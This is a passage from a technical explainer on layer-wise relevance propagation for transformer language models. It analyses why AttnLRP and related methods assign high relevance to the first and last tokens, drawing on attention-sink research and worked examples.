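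Only about half of the improvement over the fixed-attention rule comes from the new attention rules. The researchers replaced the older rules one group at a time. On IMDB, the new attention rules raised the score from 1.72 to 2.09, and the new gate rule raised it to 2.50. On Wikipedia, the score rose from 7.85 to 9.49 and then to 10.93. With Mixtral, top-1 accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the new attention rules, to 0.78 with the new gate rule, and to 0.96 with a new rule for the softmax that chooses among the feed-forward networks. The methods differed very little on Flan-T5, which has no gates and does not choose among feed-forward networks.

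Results on image models are similar. On a standard vision transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the fixed-attention rule 6.06 when both handled the linear layers with a variant of the epsilon rule that favours positive contributions. With the plain epsilon rule, the fixed-attention rule scored only 2.53, so the choice of rule for the linear layers mattered far more than the treatment of attention.

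Achtibat and colleagues describe no step that removes the start token from these tests. Their sample heatmap for LLaMa 2 includes it, so it was probably part of the deletion experiments too. If so, the area scores are weak evidence of whether its relevance is too high. Most of AttnLRP's lead on Wikipedia comes from the test that adds tokens back to an all-zero prompt, most relevant first, where the average logit was 9.08, against 6.43 for the fixed-attention rule. A ranking that restores the start token early may do well on this test regardless of how it orders the words, because the model has hardly ever run without a start token.

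The SQuAD results are more informative if the researchers looked for the most relevant token in the whole prompt. A first or last token with the highest relevance would then have counted as a miss. AttnLRP missed on only 4% of the Mixtral questions and 6% of the Flan-T5 questions, so the first or last token can't have had the highest relevance more often than that. But if the researchers searched only the passage that contains the answer, the results don't show how AttnLRP treats the first and last tokens of the prompt.

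The fixed-attention rule missed on half of the Mixtral questions, and the paper doesn't count how many of these misses fell on the start token. Bias towards the start token can't explain all of them. On a question about which country Normandy is in, the rule gave the highest relevance to "Normandy" instead of "France", and on another question its heatmap looked like random noise.

Later comparisons used other measures. You et al. compared LRP with leave-one-out scores. Arras et al. found in their subject–verb test that AttnLRP beat the fixed-attention rule on BERT and Llama models but not on GPT-2.

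The researchers also tested the relevance scores of individual neurons by changing the neurons' activations. Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". Using AttnLRP, the researchers found a neuron in layer 17 that responds to texts about cold places. When they switched it off and strongly activated a neuron associated with sweets, the model continued a similar prompt with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The scores can therefore help find neurons that influence the output. However, both neurons belong to feed-forward networks, which the fixed-attention rule can also score.

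### Computing the scores as a modified gradient

The first software for AttnLRP calculated the relevance at every layer explicitly. Arras and colleagues showed that gradient × input gives the same scores if the gradients of a few operations are changed while their outputs stay the same, as they had shown for the fixed-attention rule.

LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* shows why this works, using a feed-forward block as an example. The epsilon rule divides by a layer's output and multiplies by its input. One layer's output is the next layer's input, so along a chain of linear layers these factors cancel and only the ordinary gradient remains. At an activation function such as SiLU they don't cancel, leaving a factor of $\text{SiLU}(x)/x$, which LXT uses in place of the true slope. For an input of 2, SiLU returns 1.76, so LXT uses 0.88 instead of the true slope of 1.09.

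For a product $z = z_a z_b$, the modified version is

$$\hat z = \tfrac{1}{2} z_a z_b + \bigl[\tfrac{1}{2} z_a z_b\bigr]_{\text{detached}} .$$

Its value is still $z$, but the software treats the second half as a constant, so the slope with respect to $z_a$ is only $\tfrac{1}{2}z_b$. Let $g$ be the gradient that arrives at the product, whose relevance is then $R = g z$. Gradient × input gives

$$R_a = z_a \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} z_b \, g = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g z = \tfrac{1}{2} R ,$$

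which is the equal split. The same holds for $z_b$.

Softmax needs no modification because its rule is already gradient × input. In a standard transformer, AttnLRP therefore differs from plain gradient × input in only three ways: it halves the gradient at products, replaces the gradient of activation functions with the ratio of output to input, and treats the divisors in normalization layers as constants.

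Arras and colleagues timed both implementations on 1,000 sentences. The modified gradient was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast for a BERT model and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast for Llama 3.2 1B, depending on the graphics processor. LXT has since adopted the method.

Memory can still be a constraint. In the 2024 benchmark, AttnLRP on LLaMa 2-70b exceeded the combined 160 GB of four GPUs before prompts reached the maximum length of 4,096 tokens. Removing tokens one at a time needs far less memory but takes one run of the model per token.

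### Later versions and what they do with attention

Several newer methods have adopted LRP's treatment of normalization and gates, but most leave out AttnLRP's rules for attention.

DynamicLRP uses these rules selectively. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) designed it to avoid LXT's need for a modified version of each type of model. It attaches a rule to each basic operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, and follows the graph of operations that PyTorch, a deep-learning library, records to compute gradients. PyTorch doesn't store the inputs of an addition because the gradient doesn't depend on them, so DynamicLRP postpones propagating relevance through the addition until it has recovered the inputs from further back in the graph.

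With rules for 47 operations, the program could handle 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including small versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. This figure measures how many operations the rules cover, not whether the resulting scores are right. Lee and Millan Arias tested the scores for text on two models trained to answer SQuAD questions. They turned on AttnLRP's rules for Flan-T5-large, and the top-scoring token was part of the correct answer 95.06% of the time. The figure was 93.70% for RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, which they tested with those rules off. The models differ in too many other ways for these results to show the effect of the rules. For a vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias skipped softmax and sent relevance only through the last multiplication in each attention layer.

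Their rule for addition also differs from AttnLRP's, dividing relevance between the two terms in proportion to their absolute values. As with the similar remedy of Chefer and colleagues, the scores stay bounded, but a term that lowered the output can get a positive score.

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding which internal parts of a model matter for a task, treats attention weights and normalization divisors as constants and splits relevance equally at gates. It builds on activation patching, which runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's output with its output on a second prompt, and measures how the answer changes. Doing this for every component is slow, so attribution patching estimates the effect by multiplying the change in the component's output by the gradient. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with the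 corresponding factor from LRP.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives another an object and the model has to name the recipient. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for the ordinary gradient. The improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention layers, and they suggest that a more careful choice of attention rules might help. The test concerns internal components, so good results don't imply that the scores of input tokens are equally accurate.

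*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used relevance patching, again with fixed attention weights, to find circuits in models of up to 4 billion parameters. A circuit is a set of components that a model needs for a particular task. The study then disabled the circuits and measured how much performance suffered. Circuits of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks scored 0.11 on average when selected by relevance patching, and 0.56 when selected by a method based on integrated gradients. The gap was much smaller for circuits of individual neurons, at 0.52 and 0.57 in Gemma 2 2B. The two methods also select circuits of different composition, so the results don't isolate the effect of the LRP rules.

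The R-lens takes a third approach and uses the ordinary gradient in attention layers, without fixing the weights or halving the products. It translates a vector from inside the model into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, based on the vector's average effect on the final layer. An earlier tool, the J-lens, computes this effect with ordinary gradients throughout, and its lists for early layers often consist of unrelated tokens. The R-lens changes the gradients at normalization layers, activation functions and gates according to the LRP rules, which made the early lists more coherent in most of the models tested.

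## How relevance collects at the first and last positions

The fixed-attention rule and AttnLRP assign different amounts of relevance to the attention weights. But under both, relevance in a decoder-only model can only stay at its position or move to an earlier one, because the causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. This restriction explains much of why scores are high at the two ends of a prompt. The worked calculations below apply the rules to invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism.

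### What stays at the last position

To explain a predicted token, Achtibat and colleagues start the backward pass by setting relevance to that token's logit at the position that predicted it and to zero at every other position. Attention can move some of this relevance to earlier tokens, but none of it can move back, so the last token's final score is the relevance that stayed at its position throughout the backward pass.

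If a fraction $a$ leaves in each of $L$ layers, the share that stays is

$$(1-a)^L .$$

Over the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the last token keeps 52% of the relevance if $a$ is 0.02, 19% if it is 0.05 and 3% if it is 0.10. Even 3% can stand out in a heatmap, because the rest is spread over all the other tokens. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the others would average 0.19% each, about an eighteenth of the last token's share.

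In practice $a$ differs between layers, and a layer that copies an answer from earlier in the prompt may send away much more relevance than the layers around it. Under AttnLRP, $a$ also has to include the relevance that softmax absorbs.

The closest measurement comes from encoder models. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) splits the output of each attention block into a vector from the token's own position and a vector from the other tokens, and compares their lengths. Based on attention weights alone, 97% of the mixture in BERT-base came from other tokens. Including the residual connection and LayerNorm reduced this to 18.8% on average, with individual values from 1.3% to 61.3%. For RoBERTa-base the average was 16.2%.

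A vector's length does not reliably indicate its relevance, since a long vector may have no effect on the logit being explained. But if $a$ really were 0.188 in a 32-layer model, only 0.13% of the relevance would stay at the last position, which is less than the average token's share in the 500-token prompt. So under the retention argument, the last token would be prominent only if $a$ is small in most layers.

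The peak also spreads out when the answer has several tokens. For Mixtral, Achtibat and colleagues computed a heatmap for each token of the correct answer and summed the heatmaps, so relevance started at several positions near the end.

### What reaches the first position

Relevance that leaves the last token can move again in the next layer down. Part of the relevance at a token in the middle of the prompt stays there, and part moves to the tokens before it. The first token has none before it, so relevance that reaches it cannot move to another token.

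*MIRROR* uses a version of this argument to justify leaving the first token out of its heatmaps, and calls that token a "relevance sink". It points out that all later positions attend to the first token's key and value, and that relevance flows back from them. This explains only part of the effect, because those later positions can also attend to the second token, so visibility alone would predict similar scores for both. The difference is that the second token loses relevance to the first.

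Suppose a prompt consists of a start token, a keyword and a last token. In every layer, the last token sends 3% of its relevance to the keyword and 2% to the start token, and the keyword sends 5% to the start token. The relevance then ends up as follows (rounded):

| Layers | Start token | Keyword | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 17% | 66% |
| 16 | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| 32 | 61% | 20% | 19% |
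| 64 | 89% | 8% | 4% |

After 32 layers, the start token has three times as much relevance as the keyword, even though the last token passed more relevance to the keyword than to the start token in every layer. More words in between give relevance more paths to the start token, and it cannot move from there back to later tokens.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network with attention layers but no residual connections, the first token's share of the cumulative attention approaches 100% for every position in the text as the number of layers grows. The proof relies on the fact that softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero. Limiting each position to a window of recent tokens slows the convergence but does not prevent it. If the first few tokens can all attend to each other, the attention converges on them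 as a group instead of on the first token alone.

Residual connections hold relevance back. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe each layer as a mixture of staying in place and moving with attention,

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda_t$ is the weight of attention in layer $t$. In an infinitely deep network, everything still ends up at the first token if the sum of the $\lambda_t$ is infinite. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep a share. Real models have a few dozen layers, so one would expect something in between, with high values at both ends.

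AttnLRP loses a little relevance at the first position. The first token's attention weight on itself is always 1, so softmax absorbs all the relevance that reaches this weight, which is half of what enters the attention layer at that position. If 4% of the first token's relevance entered attention in each layer, 2% would be lost per layer, and relevance that arrived at the top of a 32-layer model would shrink by almost half by the time it reached the bottom. The fixed-attention rule does not have this loss.

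In many models, the leak is probably smaller than that. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that in Llama 3 8B, from about the second layer onwards, the first token's vector in the residual stream is much longer than those of other tokens, while its value vectors are much shorter. Attention then adds only a tiny amount at the first position compared with what is already there, so little relevance enters the attention layer.

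### Negative shares

The percentages in the table behave like probabilities, as do the mixtures of Wu and colleagues and Herasimchyk and colleagues. They are never negative and add up to 100%, so no token can have more than 100%. LRP relevance can be negative for some tokens, so another token's share of the total can exceed 100%.

Suppose the start token lowers the output slightly in every layer, so that its share is −5% and the last token's is 105%. In the formula for the relevance that stays at the last token, $a$ is now −0.05. After 32 layers, the last token has $1.05^{32}$, or 476%, of the logit, and the start token has −376%. For a logit of 10, the scores would be about +48 and −38.

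The formula still holds algebraically, but $a$ is not the probability that a unit of relevance leaves. The total at the first position also doesn't have to grow from layer to layer, because positive and negative relevance arriving there can cancel. In LXT's example about the pets, the start token's relevance is negative in the later layers but stands out in the early ones. The backward pass goes through the later layers first, so this would fit negative relevance arriving first, followed by a larger amount of positive relevance.

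The layers would rarely all push in the same direction, so 476% is an extreme case. But it shows that shares of a few percent per layer can produce very large scores of opposite sign at the first and last positions.

### The same pattern in gradients

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory with ten pretrained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, including several from the Qwen family. They used 1,000 web texts cut to 256 tokens and measured how strongly the probability of the predicted token responded to small changes in each input token. Many of the resulting profiles were U-shaped, with the greatest influence at the beginning and end.

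Across three collections of text, the profile calculated from the mixing weights was close to the measured one. To turn one into the other, influence would have to move by an average of 9% of the prompt's length. When the calculation left out residual connections, the average distance was 62%, because almost all the influence was then assigned to the first token.

They also tested the retention argument directly by multiplying the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. Weaker attention should leave more influence near the end, and stronger attention should move more to the front. The change went in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

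Training is not necessary for this pattern. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, analysed models with random weights, in which each position attends about equally to all the tokens it can see. With four tokens and one layer, each token has a quarter of the influence on the last position. With two layers and no residual connections, the shares are already 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%, from first to last. For a long text and $H$ layers, the influence at relative position $x$ (0 at the start, 1 at the end) is

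$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1},$$

which grows without limit towards the start. Residual connections add a separate spike of $(1-\alpha)^H$ at the last token, where $\alpha$ is the weight of attention. This is the same expression as the share of relevance that stays. It doesn't shrink as the text gets longer, but it does shrink with depth.

In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048 tokens, the ranking of positions by gradient size correlated at 0.99 with the ranking from the formula. Removing the positional encoding made almost no difference.

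These results make it plausible that the routes through the network favour the first and last positions regardless of the text, but they don't establish the same bias in LRP. Both studies measured the size of gradients, which is never negative, whereas LRP multiplies a modified gradient by the input and keeps the sign. A large gradient at the first token could therefore come with a positive, negative or small relevance score.

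### The start token as a constant

The first position attends only to itself, so later tokens cannot affect its internal state. Gu and colleagues note that this state is what a chain of feed-forward steps would compute from the token's embedding alone. If a model places the same start token before every input, that token has the same residual stream, keys and values in every prompt.

The start token adds $A_{j1}V_1$ to a head's output at position $j$, where $A_{j1}$ is the attention weight and $V_1$ is the constant value. Under the fixed-attention rule, the start token therefore receives the fraction $A_{j1}V_1/z$ of the relevance at an output $z$, just as a bias $b$ absorbs $b/z$. A reader of the heatmap cannot tell from this relevance which word mattered, because no word has changed the start token's state.

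Unlike a true bias, the start token's contribution changes with the prompt, because each head multiplies a constant vector by an attention weight that depends on the prompt. The amount of relevance arriving from the layers above also varies, so two prompts can give the same start token very different scores.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reached a similar view through experiments. It examined a few extremely large components of the residual stream, which often occur at the starting token. Their values hardly varied between inputs. After replacing them with fixed values or with zero, the researchers concluded that they act as "fixed but important biases".

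*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP and leaves out the relevance of bias terms on the grounds that they carry no information about the particular input. The same reasoning supports ignoring relevance from the start token's value, but not from the attention weight on it, because other tokens helped determine that weight.

The same argument applies to any fixed opening. If every prompt begins with the same 50-token system instruction, all 50 tokens have the same internal states each time, because none of them can attend to the user's text.

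It fails when the first token is an ordinary word. Prompts that begin with "My" and "Please" have different states at the first position, at least initially. The position may still attract a lot of attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that models trained without a start token still form an attention sink at whichever token comes first, though a slightly weaker one.

Even when the first token is an ordinary word, its vector can become nearly constant across inputs. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the MIRROR team) studied Qwen3-4B, which has no start token. Before the seventh layer, the first token's vector is about as long as those of other tokens. In the seventh layer, normalization and the feed-forward network together make it hundreds of times longer. Its length and direction then stay almost the same throughout the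 middle layers, whatever the input.

After the seventh layer, the vector at the first position barely depends on the word there. LRP's backward pass still carries the relevance that arrives at this vector down to the word's embedding, so "Please" could come out as the most relevant word in the prompt. This would fit LXT's warning that attributions for Qwen 3 lean towards the first token.

### One attention head, step by step

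A small example shows how the rules divide relevance within a single layer. The last position attends to a start token, a keyword and itself, with attention scores of $\ln 8$ (about 2.08), 0 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 8/10, 1/10 and 1/10. The component being explained has values of 0.25, 3 and 1. The start token's value is small, in line with what Gu and colleagues observed. The head's output is

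$$0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.60 .$$

The head contributes 0.6 and the residual stream contributes 1.4, for a total of 2.0. Relevance of 2.0 arrives from above. Both methods first divide this relevance between the two branches in proportion to their contributions, so 1.4 stays in the residual stream at the last position and 0.6 enters the head.

The fixed-attention rule then divides the 0.6 according to the three products. The start token gets 0.20 and the keyword 0.30. The last token gets 0.10 from the head and 1.40 from the residual stream, or 1.50 in total.

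AttnLRP halves each product. The values get 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, and the attention weights get the same amounts, which sum to 0.30. For the start token's attention score, the softmax rule gives

$$2.08 \times (0.10 - 0.8 \times 0.30) = -0.29 .$$

The result is negative because the start token has 80% of the attention but its weight received only a third of the relevance. The other two tokens have scores of zero, so they receive no relevance. Since a relevance of 0.30 went into softmax and −0.29 came out, the constant absorbs the difference of 0.59.

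The −0.29 then splits equally between the start token's key and the last token's query:

| | Start token | Keyword | Last token | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 0 |
| Values | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Keys | −0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Softmax constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
| **AttnLRP, total** | **−0.05** | **0.15** | **1.30** | **0.59** |
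| **Fixed-attention rule, total** | **0.20** | **0.30** | **1.50** | **0** |

AttnLRP lowers the scores at the first and last positions, but it also halves the keyword's score. In a heatmap scaled to the largest score, the keyword would appear at 20% of full intensity under the fixed-attention rule and at 12% under AttnLRP.

Leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when a token is removed, differ from the scores of both rules. Without the start token, the keyword and the last token would each get half of the attention, and the output would rise from 2.0 to 3.4. The start token's leave-one-out score is therefore −1.4. AttnLRP gives it the right sign but a much smaller magnitude, and the fixed-attention rule gives it the wrong sign. The keyword's leave-one-out score is 0.27, closer to the fixed-attention rule's 0.30 than to AttnLRP's 0.15.

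Start tokens do not always receive negative scores. If the start token's value were 3 and the keyword's 0.25, AttnLRP would give the start token +1.40 and the fixed-attention rule would give it +2.40. The score of −0.29 also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the attention scores.

In the original example, the start token gets eight times as much attention as the keyword but scores lower under both rules, because its value is small and there is only one layer. It would dominate only if its contributions were larger or accumulated over many layers.

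### Which steps carry over to encoder models

The retention argument also applies to a BERT classifier that reads its answer from CLS, with CLS in place of the last token. If we take the 18.8% that Kobayashi and colleagues measured as the share of relevance that leaves CLS at each layer, 8% would remain there after BERT-base's 12 layers. But CLS can also get relevance back, because the other tokens attend to it.

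The accumulation argument does not apply without a causal mask, because relevance can then move in both directions and leave any position. CLS and SEP attend to the whole input, so their states change with the text. The arithmetic for a single head still holds, with CLS as the attending position that receives the query's share of relevance.

Translation models combine both designs. Relevance starts in the decoder, which produces the translation, and part of it passes to the encoder at every decoder layer, as Voita and colleagues describe. The decoder has a causal mask, so retention and accumulation can affect the scores of the words already translated. The encoder, which processes the source sentence, has no such mask, so the high relevance that Voita and colleagues found at the source's end-of-sentence token must have another cause.

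## The view that the end scores report what the model does

High relevance scores at the two ends of a prompt may accurately reflect the computation. If a model assembles its answer at the last position and relies on the first token in most of its layers, a correct attribution should score both tokens highly, even if this is little help to someone looking for keywords. The developers of LXT interpret the scores this way in their documentation, and much research on how transformers use their first token supports part of that interpretation.

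### The relevance trace for the cats and dogs

LXT's developers calculated the relevance of every token in the sentence about the pets at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so the plot shows how relevance is spread across the tokens at each layer, from the top of the model down.

They attribute the high score for the final "my" to its role as the query in the attention layers and to the model writing its prediction at that position. They say that in the later layers the prediction is already fixed as "dogs" and the model no longer uses the other tokens. They take the start token's negative relevance in those layers as a hint that the model might use that token as a "scratch pad". LXT also has a trace of the same sentence for TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and describes the same pattern.

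The account of the last token is plausible but incomplete, since some of that token's score may be relevance that never left the last position. The plots also divide each layer's scores by the largest absolute score in that layer, so they can't show whether the start token's positive relevance in the early layers is larger than its negative relevance in the later ones.

The idea that the start token serves as a scratch pad is a conjecture, and the causal mask counts against it. The start token can't attend to anything after it, so the model can't store information about the prompt there. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) make this point in *BOS Summary*. While the model reads the prompt, they let the start token attend to all of it in a single layer, so that later tokens can use the resulting summary. On four models that process images and text, average accuracy over four benchmarks was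 a modest 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The models also attended less to the start token and more to the content of the prompt.

A weaker version of the conjecture, that later positions use the start token as a fixed input, is still tenable. Most research on attention sinks describes something like this.

### A place for unneeded attention

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. The term comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how models can process endless text without storing the keys and values of every earlier token. Keeping only the most recent tokens failed as soon as the first few dropped out of memory. The paper measured this by perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means that a model is as uncertain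 as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, and 5.40 with the first four and the latest 1,020.

Their explanation starts from softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head must still attend to something when no token is relevant. Every position can attend to the first token, so models easily learn to use it for this. Some models depend on it less than others. Falcon 7B had a perplexity of 17.90 without the initial tokens and 12.12 with one of them, a far smaller difference than in Llama.

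*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this explanation for an artificial task. The model has to output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. The ordinary tokens need informative values so that the model can average them at the trigger. To output zero, the model therefore has to put its attention on a token whose value is close to zero, and only the start token is available for that. Any single-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must give the start token nearly all the attention at every non-trigger position. In deeper models, this must happen in at least one layer and at one position. Replacing softmax with a function whose outputs need not sum to one makes the sink unnecessary.

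Trained language models fit this picture in several respects. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had one on natural text and 91% on random tokens, so the sink hardly depends on meaning. The first token's key vector is small, but it points in much the same direction as the queries of other tokens, which is enough to give it high attention scores. Its value vector is also small, so Gu and colleagues compare it to a bias added to the keys, which stores surplus attention without contributing much content. They also trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, and these models developed no sinks.

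*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* proposes that attention sinks, which leave many heads doing almost nothing, prevent over-mixing. Every attention layer averages information across positions, and after enough averaging the vectors at different positions become hard to tell apart. A head that attends to a token with a tiny value vector leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. To test this, the researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much further without the start token, and the attention maps were smoother.

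They also describe a head in Gemma's first layer that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. Among the tokens shown, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. If over-mixing is the problem, larger models should need stronger sinks. The share of heads that give the start token at least 80% of their attention is 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. This fits the prediction, though three models from one family can't rule out other explanations.

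These models therefore do use the first token, and this behaviour is widespread, regardless of how LRP scores it. The same research doesn't support the last token's score to a comparable degree, because no later position can attend to that token. The best argument for the last token's score is still that the model forms its prediction there.

### Separator tokens in BERT

Encoders show a similar pattern. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each split into two paragraphs with a SEP token after each paragraph. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the two SEP tokens. If attention were spread evenly over a 128-token passage, they would receive about 1.6%.

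Clark and colleagues suggest that attending to SEP is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. For example, in one layer 8 head with a recognisable function, the objects of verbs attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to SEP. There is also evidence against the idea that SEP collects a summary of the passage for other tokens to use. It would then be expected to attend to many words, but more than 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other separator.

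They then measured how strongly BERT's training loss responds to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the response to attention on SEP was very small. This bears directly on LRP. Under the fixed-attention rule, the relevance that token $i$ receives through the attention of position $j$ can be written as

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = A_{ji}\sum_p V_{ip}\,g_p, \qquad g_p = \frac{R(O_{jp})}{O_{jp}},$$

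where $g_p$ is the relevance per unit of component $p$ of the head's output. The sum is also the slope of the model's output with respect to the attention weight $A_{ji}$, if the slope follows LRP's modified gradients. An attention weight can't exceed one, so a token whose slope is close to zero gets little relevance from that head even if it has nearly all the attention. If the loss and the logit behave alike here, LRP should give SEP little relevance in those layers.

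The result concerns BERT before fine-tuning. The survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that after fine-tuning, CLS and SEP both receive a lot of attention, though how much varies with the task. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found that in the last layer, CLS attended most to SEP on most tasks and to punctuation on the other three. Relevance could therefore pass directly from CLS to the end of the input, provided that SEP's values affect the classification. *A Primer in BERTology* also warns against drawing conclusions from attention between words alone if attention to special tokens is important in the model.

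A no-op of this kind might explain the high relevance of the end-of-sentence token in Voita and colleagues' encoder. But their rule also divides relevance according to contributions, so attention to the token wouldn't be enough on its own to give it high relevance.

### High attention, small contribution

The main objection to using this research to defend LRP is that most of it measures attention, and LRP doesn't score tokens by attention. If the start token's value vector is close to zero, a head can constantly attend to it while adding almost nothing to the head's output. On this argument, attention sinks are a reason to expect the start token to have low relevance, and a high score would look suspicious.

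Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured the difference between attention and contribution. They take a layer's output at position $j$ as an arrow and ask what fraction of its length each token supplies:

$$c_{ji} = \frac{O_j \cdot A_{ji}V_i}{\|O_j\|^2} = A_{ji}\;\frac{\|V_i\|}{\|O_j\|}\;\cos(O_j, V_i).$$

Here $V_i$ is the value after the head's output matrix, and $O_j$ is the sum over all heads. The contribution weight is thus the product of the attention, the relative length of the value and its alignment with the output. The weight is negative if the value points against the output, and the weights of all tokens in all heads sum to one.

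To check that these weights reflect importance, Cunningham and Cirone set the values of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in each layer and measured the rise in perplexity. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and educational web text, and did not remove attention sinks. Removing the tokens with the highest contribution weights raised perplexity more than removing those with the highest attention, and removing the tokens with the lowest contribution weights raised it less than removing those with the lowest attention. Accounting for the direction of the values improved the results most.

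They then asked what determines the first token's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the fraction of the variation in contribution weights that each quantity explains on web text.

| Predictor | First token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Alignment with the output | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention × alignment | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length of value × alignment | 0.725 | 0.021 |

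Attention is a fair guide to how much ordinary tokens contribute to the output, but it is almost useless for the first token. On average, the first token received 70.8% of the attention but supplied only 14.2% of the output. The paper prints identical figures for the 3B and 8B Llama models, so one of the rows may be a copying error. The gap was smaller in the 1B model, where the first token received 63.2% of the attention and supplied 24.3% of the output.

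This refutes any argument that infers relevance from attention alone, but it is a weaker objection to LRP, which doesn't rely on that inference. Under the fixed-attention rule, a token gets its attention weight times its value times $g$. Replacing $g$ with the output $O_j$ and dividing by the output's squared length gives the contribution weight. Both measures shrink the score of a token with a small value, and AttnLRP does the same for the half of the relevance that flows through the values. A high start-token score under these rules therefore can't result from high attention alone.

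A 14% share is still large for one token. At a position that can attend to 200 tokens, it would be more than 30 times the average share of the other 199, which is 0.43%. Contributions of this size in many layers, combined with the accumulation described earlier, could well put the start token at the top of a heatmap.

A token's contribution to the layer's output can also differ from its contribution to the answer. Suppose the start token adds (−0.1, 0.4) to an output with two components and all the other tokens together add (1.1, 0.1), for a total of (1.0, 0.5). The start token's contribution weight is 0.1/1.25, or 8%. But the start token gets 80% of the relevance if the logit being explained depends only on the second component, and −10% if it depends only on the first. Contribution weights don't depend on which answer the user wants to explain, so they can't confirm or refute a particular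 LRP score.

### Small values that still have an effect

The first token's values are unusual in direction as well as length. Cunningham and Cirone found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value had an average cosine of about −0.2 with the other tokens' values, which had a cosine of about +0.2 with each other. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) also reports small sink values that point slightly against the rest.

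Cunningham and Cirone think that the first token cancels noise. A head spreads many tiny attention weights over irrelevant tokens, and because the values of these tokens share a direction, their contributions add up. The first token's value subtracts from the sum. The evidence they give is an experiment on 128 texts, in which perplexity rose steadily as they shrank the first token's value towards zero in layers 2 to 30 without changing the attention weights. If the token merely absorbed attention, shrinking a value that was already small should have made little difference.

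They also derive how long a head's output is when the start token gets a share $\alpha$ of the attention:

$$\|O\| \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 s^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2},$$

with $s$ for the length of the start token's value, $\kappa$ for the typical length of what the other tokens supply, and $\gamma$ for the dot product between the two. Because $\gamma$ is negative, the output is shortest before the start token has all the attention. With $\kappa = 1$, $s = 0.3$ and a cosine of −0.2, for example, the minimum comes at $\alpha = 0.88$, where the length is 0.27. With all the attention on the start token it is 0.30. In this example, then, the low length of the value does most of the work of quieting the head, and the opposing direction adds a little.

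The opposing direction is one possible explanation for the negative relevance in LXT's trace. If the other tokens together raise the logit of "dogs", a value that points against them will tend to lower it. But the cosine of −0.2 is weak, and the sign for any one answer depends on $g$. The softmax rule can also produce a negative score for the start token, as in the single-head example.

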